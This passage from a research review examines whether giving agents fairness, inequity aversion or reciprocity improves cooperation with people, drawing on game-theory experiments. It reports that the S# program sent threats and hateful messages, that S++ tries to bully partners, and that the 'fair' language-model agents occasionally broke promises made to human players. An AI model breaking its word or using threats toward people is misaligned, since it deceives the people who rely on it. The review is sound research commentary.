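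The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), wants people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and easy for developers to overlook when they pursue efficiency.

The evidence on earnings adds another objection to hiding the machine. Many people give more when a person will receive the money. If the machine is hidden and no person receives the money, the extra amount they meant for a human being reaches no one. When a person does benefit, the designer can say so, which may recover some of the lost generosity without deception.

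Hidden machines could also harm real people. In the experiments that used false labels, people received less cooperation because their partners believed they were bots. If machines often passed as human, people would have more reason to suspect each other of being bots. Dvorak and colleagues' result suggests that this uncertainty alone may do little damage, but the lower contributions in Bonn suggest that it can do some.

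## Does giving agents fairness and reciprocity help them cooperate with people?

A designer who knows that people care about fairness can give an agent a preference for fairness too, or keep the agent's original goal and have it learn to predict what fair-minded people will do. Both approaches can produce generous offers, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different information and fail in different situations.

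### Being fair and predicting fairness

Suppose an agent proposes how to split 100 coins in the ultimatum game, and the responder comes from the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The table compares five proposers.

| Proposer | Offer | People who accept | Agent's average earnings | Person's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, trained with its own copy | 1 | 30% | 29.7 | 0.3 |
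| Selfish, predicts people | 34 | 90% | 59.4 | 30.6 |
| Helpful, predicts people | 45 or more | 100% | 55 or less | 45 or more |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.5, β = 0.25), trained with its own copy | 25 | 60% | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Inequity-averse (β = 0.6) | 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The helpful agent tries to maximize the two players' combined earnings. Any accepted offer gives the pair 100 coins, so the agent only needs an offer that nobody refuses. Its goal doesn't determine how far above 45 the offer should be.

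Of the two inequity-averse agents, the one with β above 0.5 prefers an even split for its own sake, so it doesn't need to know anything about people. The agent with β at 0.25 offers the least that its copy will accept, which is 25 coins, and 40% of people reject that offer. An agent can dislike inequality and still make offers that many people find insulting, because self-play has taught it only what its copy tolerates.

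A dislike of being behind can also cost the agent money when it is the responder. With α = 4, it would reject the 34 coins that the selfish people in this population offer, and its average earnings would fall from about 43 coins to 33. It gets nothing in return in a single game, but over many games people might learn to offer it more.

The weakness of the agent that predicts people is that it is fair only when unfairness would lower its own payoff. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, this selfish agent would keep everything, while the agent with β = 0.6 would still give away half.

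### Guilt and envy in games that unfold over time

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares payoffs from one decision. In a longer game, players earn rewards at different moments, so a player who eats an apple one step before everyone else would briefly count as ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by giving each player a running total of recent rewards that fades over time:

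e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the player eats it and about 0.35 ten steps later. At every step, the program compares these totals and subtracts the α and β penalties from the agent's reward.

The same values of α and β therefore have a different effect here than in a single decision. If an agent stays ahead of everyone and γλ is 0.9, the penalty for one extra apple adds up to β × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or ten times β. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05 and α = 5. They chose these values because the agents learned well with them, not because they match people.

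The researchers compare the penalty for being ahead to guilt and the penalty for being behind to envy. They tested each separately in groups of five agents that learned together, using two games:

- In Cleanup, players collect apples, which grow more slowly the dirtier a nearby river gets. Each game begins with so much waste that no apples grow. Cleaning the river earns nothing, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard to do it.
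- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. If players strip an area bare, nothing grows there again.

In both games, a player can also pay 1 point to fine another player 50.

Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. Two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected far more apples than selfish agents did. Guilt penalizes an agent for being ahead, and the agent can reduce that penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, because fining another agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

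Harvest gave the opposite result. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, while a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. The envious agent fined players who took too much, and they learned to take less, but the fines used up much of what the group gained.

The timing of the penalties mattered as much as their size. When Hughes and colleagues delayed them, the benefit disappeared. Selfish play in these games brings rewards at once and does its damage much later, so agents find it hard to learn from the damage. Inequity aversion penalizes the agent immediately. Part of its benefit therefore comes from making learning easier, and that part is little evidence of how people would react to the finished agent.

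### Weighing the other player's reward

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, express it as an angle θ and train an agent to maximize

own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

At 0° the agent is selfish, and at 45° it weighs its own reward and the other player's equally. Unlike an inequity-averse agent, it values a gain to the other player even when that player is already ahead.

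In their game, Coins, two players move around a small room collecting coins. Each coin matches the colour of one player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. An agent therefore gains from taking the other player's colour only if cos θ is greater than 2 sin θ, or θ is below about 27°. In training, selfish agents took every coin they could, and their combined score stayed near zero. Agents with θ = 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

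The angle θ needed for cooperation depends on the game. In the public goods game where each token returns 0.4 to each of four players, giving a token costs the agent 0.6 and raises the others' average by 0.4. The agent gives only if θ is above about 56°, so the 45° agent that behaves well in Coins would contribute nothing.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a paper that appeared online in July 2026, combine concern for the other player with a dislike of inequality. With two players, the agent maximizes

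(w × Rₛ^ρ + (1 − w) × Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Rₛ is its own return, Rₒ is the other's, and w is the weight on its own. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ penalize inequality. With equal weights, returns of 8 and 2 are worth 5 when ρ is 1 but only about 4.2 when ρ is 0.2, while returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases. The formula uses the whole future return, so the agent also takes into account inequality that hasn't happened yet.

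The researchers trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times in a 1,000-step game.

| What each agent maximized | Runs in which both cleaned | Combined reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion, as in Hughes and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
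| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

Agents that maximized the average always settled into one cleaner and one harvester. This split may be acceptable between two programs, but an agent that has only ever harvested might leave all the cleaning to a person.

Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the reward. More weight on the other player's return led to more cleaning, up to a point. A stronger dislike of inequality spread the rewards and the work more evenly without increasing the total work. The combined reward also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers tuned w and ρ separately for each game. The agents rarely punished free riders, which the researchers list as a limitation.

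### Answering cooperation with cooperation

An agent can reciprocate without having any preference for fairness. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built such an agent from two rounds of self-play. One round produced a selfish policy by having each copy maximize its own reward, and the other produced a cooperative policy by having both copies maximize the sum of their rewards. The finished agent switches between the two policies.

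1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. When its partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative move. The difference in the partner's reward is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It adds these gains to a running balance.
4. When the balance passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained. Then it cooperates again.

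The estimate in the second step makes the agent more tolerant of unfamiliar play. The balance stays low when a partner cooperates in an unusual way, because the partner gains nothing by it. A clumsy move that hurts both players doesn't count against the partner either.

The paper compared this agent in Coins with agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect, and a "grim" agent that defects forever once its partner departs at all from the grim agent's own cooperative policy.

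| Strategy | Average reward with a copy | Loss from meeting a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocates | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the reciprocating agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The grim agent did as badly with a copy of itself as a pure defector did, because it treated every small difference in play as a betrayal. It would presumably do no better with people, whose play varies much more.

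Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a new selfish agent by having it play with a fixed partner. It learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated. With the reciprocating partner, it learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more as a result.

Hughes and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Lerer and Peysakhovich all tested their agents only with other agents. They found that fairness and reciprocity can help agents escape social dilemmas. Fewer experiments have tested whether such agents also cooperate better with people.

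### Whom people chose to play with again

McKee and colleagues tested social value orientation with people in three Coins studies, with a total of 501 participants. They trained selfish (0°) and prosocial (45°) agents by self-play, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions with random ones.

In the first two studies, 200 people played 12 one-minute games with the four agents and rated each agent's warmth and competence. They said they preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. In the first study, the average warmth rating was 2.5 for the prosocial agents and 0.75 for the selfish ones, on a scale from 0 to 4.

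In the third study, each of 301 people played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next game with the same agent or alone. Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.1. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the probability of choosing the agent from 50% to 68%. Perceived competence made no detectable difference (p = .88). Warmth also predicted the choice better than the person's own score did.

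These ratings don't prove that warmth caused the choice, since enjoying a game may lead someone to rate the agent as warmer. But the researchers assigned the agents at random, and people rated the prosocial ones as much warmer, so the change in reward clearly affected people's impressions.

McKee and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their first two studies, people liked agents less the more competent the agents seemed. Participants also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful selfish one. A likely reason is that a skilful selfish agent takes more of the participant's coins.

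Coins is an easy test of whether self-play agents can share a convention with people, because the colours show everyone which coins belong to whom. A prosocial agent and a person can cooperate without agreeing on anything else. A game without an obvious division would be harder. The study also measured whether people liked the agents, not whether people cooperated more with them. Several participants admitted taking a prosocial agent's coins, and some said they felt bad about it. Karpus and colleagues found that people feel less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person, but these comments suggest they can still feel some.

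### Signals, loyalty and threats

The program S++, which people cooperated with more readily when they thought it was human, comes from research on repeated games. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms across a wide range of two-player games and found that S++ did best overall. It was less successful with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

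The researchers then added messages in a new program, S#. It first computes a set of possible strategies, some of which propose a way to share the gains and punish a partner who doesn't follow it. It keeps the strategies that could earn at least its target payoff and, where possible, picks one that fits the partner's latest proposal. It then describes its plan using messages from a fixed list, such as an offer to cooperate or a threat.

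In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other or with S#, without knowing which. Messaging doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The program sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise, but participants rated the program's messages about as useful as people's.

Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than pairs of people. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to S# rarely abandoning cooperation once both players had settled into it, and usually doing what it had announced. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which nearly always left them worse off, or failed to keep their word. The researchers estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of them would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# programs.

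S# pursues its own payoff and has no concern for fairness. S++, the algorithm underlying it, begins some games by trying to bully its partner and turns to a fair arrangement when that fails. The results therefore support reciprocity as a strategy, together with clear communication, but not a preference for equal payoffs. Participants also weren't told who their partner was, so they couldn't react to that information.

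A newer experiment shows how much talking matters. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. In each round, the players earned 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

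| Partner | Communication | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Chat before every round | About 77% |

The model nearly always opened by cooperating, rarely defected first, and otherwise played much like tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move. It played this way with and without chat, but people cooperated only half the time without chat, so reciprocity alone evidently wasn't enough. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test a less reciprocal model, so the experiment can't show how much the model's behaviour contributed to cooperation once people could talk to it.

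When they could chat before every round, people most often played tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the model. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because these two strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects. The model's eight-point lead over a human partner is also uncertain, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games.

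### A fair agent that sometimes breaks its word

Wang and colleagues tested fairness more directly by giving language-model agents different instructions. Their selfish agent pursued only its own interest, their cooperative agent tried to help, and their fair agent gave its own interest slightly more weight than the pair's. The 1,152 participants met a new partner in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, knew whether that partner was a person or a machine, and exchanged two rounds of messages before choosing whether to cooperate.

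Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated about as much with the fair agent as with other people, less with the cooperative agent, and least with the selfish one. The difference between cooperation with the fair agent and with people was small and not significant (p = .3), but the study didn't include a formal test of equivalence.

Before the game, all the agents often reached an agreement to cooperate, and the fair agents did so most often. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, the selfish ones frequently broke them, and the fair ones broke them occasionally. People broke fewer promises to the fair agents than to the other agents, but they broke more promises to machines overall than to other people.

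Of the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with the fair ones, which broke a few promises. The researchers varied the agents' instructions, not the number of broken promises, so this doesn't show that a little dishonesty helps. People may have cooperated more because of other ways the fair agents differed.

People's beliefs about other participants offer a better explanation. Wang and colleagues paid people for correctly guessing how often others cooperated in the same situation. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with people. Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some expected others to return the kindness and some expected them to exploit it. These estimates predicted a person's own cooperation better than any other measure. But people's own choices may also influence their estimates, since someone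 who has just defected may guess that others defect too.

"Fair" also has a narrower meaning here than in the training experiments, because these agents followed a written instruction and weren't trained with an inequity-averse reward. The result supports making an agent look after both players' interests, but it doesn't test the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

### Fairness can leave the choice of equilibrium open

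Social preferences change how players value an outcome, so they can change which outcomes are equilibria. The next table applies three kinds of reward to the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier.

| What the agent maximizes | Both cooperate | Agent alone cooperates | Agent alone defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 1, β = 0.6) | −1 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
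| Sum of both payoffs | −2 | −5 | −5 | −6 |

The inequity-averse agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium between two such agents. But it still prefers to defect against a defector, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. The dilemma has become a Stag Hunt, and the agent needs to know what its partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is better only when

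−p − 10(1 − p) > −3

which means p must be above 78%. With the guilt term alone (α = 0), 50% would be enough. Envy makes the agent more cautious because cooperating alone becomes so unpleasant.

If such an agent's copies have learned to cooperate in self-play, it will wrongly expect everyone to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cox and colleagues ran, only 27% of students cooperated with another person. With partners like these, the agent would average −3.9 points by cooperating and −2.2 by defecting, so if it knew the true rate, it would defect despite its dislike of inequality.

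Anwar and Georgalos's game shows the same gap between preferences and beliefs in real play. If the chance of another round is at least 35%, even purely selfish players can sustain cooperation under the game's payoffs by threatening to defect later. The chance was 80%, so cooperating throughout and defecting throughout were both equilibria. A single conversation raised cooperation from 49% to 84% without changing the payoffs, probably by giving people a reason to expect others to cooperate.

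Fairness can even make coordination harder. Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 6. If both choose B, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Selfish players would rather match on either letter than get nothing. But a player with α = 2, who subtracts twice the amount by which they are behind, values the smaller share at 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, which is worse than nothing. If two such players each choose their favourite letter, both get nothing, and neither will switch.

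If the game repeats, the players could take turns, which would be fair over time. They would still have to settle who goes first, and inequity aversion gives them little reason to prefer either order. The problem is similar in Crandall and colleagues' Block Game, where two players repeatedly share a set of blocks and one combination is worth the most. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes several compromises that S# considers in a game of this kind, including taking turns, always demanding the best blocks and always giving them up. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave open how their agent should split the gains from cooperation. A reciprocating agent that expects one split may treat a person who proposes another as a defector.

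### When the players share one score

In Overcooked, the players' rewards are always equal, so both penalties in the Fehr–Schmidt formula are zero. The inequity-averse agent therefore has the same goal as an ordinary self-play agent and will learn the same arbitrary conventions. Social value orientation doesn't help either, because at 45° it multiplies every reward by about 1.4, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Players in Hanabi also share the same reward, so neither method could help a self-play agent understand a finesse.

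A person may still find a shared game unfair, for example if the agent leaves them to fetch all the onions. To address this, a designer would have to compare effort instead of points. Wei and colleagues measured how evenly their agents divided the cleaning, but the agents' reward depended only on payoffs. The designer would also need to know something about what people find tiring or enjoyable, as with the private likes and dislikes in hidden-utility training.

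### Too harsh or too kind

An agent that punishes people risks starting a feud. In the games by Hughes and colleagues, a player who loses 50 points to a fine can fine the other player back by giving up 1 point. The researchers suggest that their agents learned to avoid fining others who were likely to retaliate. People are less predictable, and in the experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, those who had been punished often took revenge on the most generous members of their group. GPT-5.2 also kept punishing for longer after a defection than people did. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent limits the risk of a feud by returning to cooperation after a set time, whatever its partner has done meanwhile, but a determined defector can exploit it again after every punishment.

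Unconditional kindness has the opposite problem, because partners can exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, an agent that maximizes the sum of both payoffs cooperates whatever its partner does. That removes any doubt about which equilibrium it will play, but a selfish partner can defect every time. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, and the agents needed others like themselves for cooperation to last. Wang and colleagues' participants took similar advantage of the agent that always cooperated.

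Reciprocity avoids both extremes, but it works only if people can see it. In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods experiment, participants saw only the group's total, and they gave about as much alongside a bot that matched the others' contributions as alongside one that always gave everything. Even when people can tell that a machine is responding to them, they may not feel obliged to respond in kind. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that people may think a machine is less entitled than a person to have its cooperation returned.
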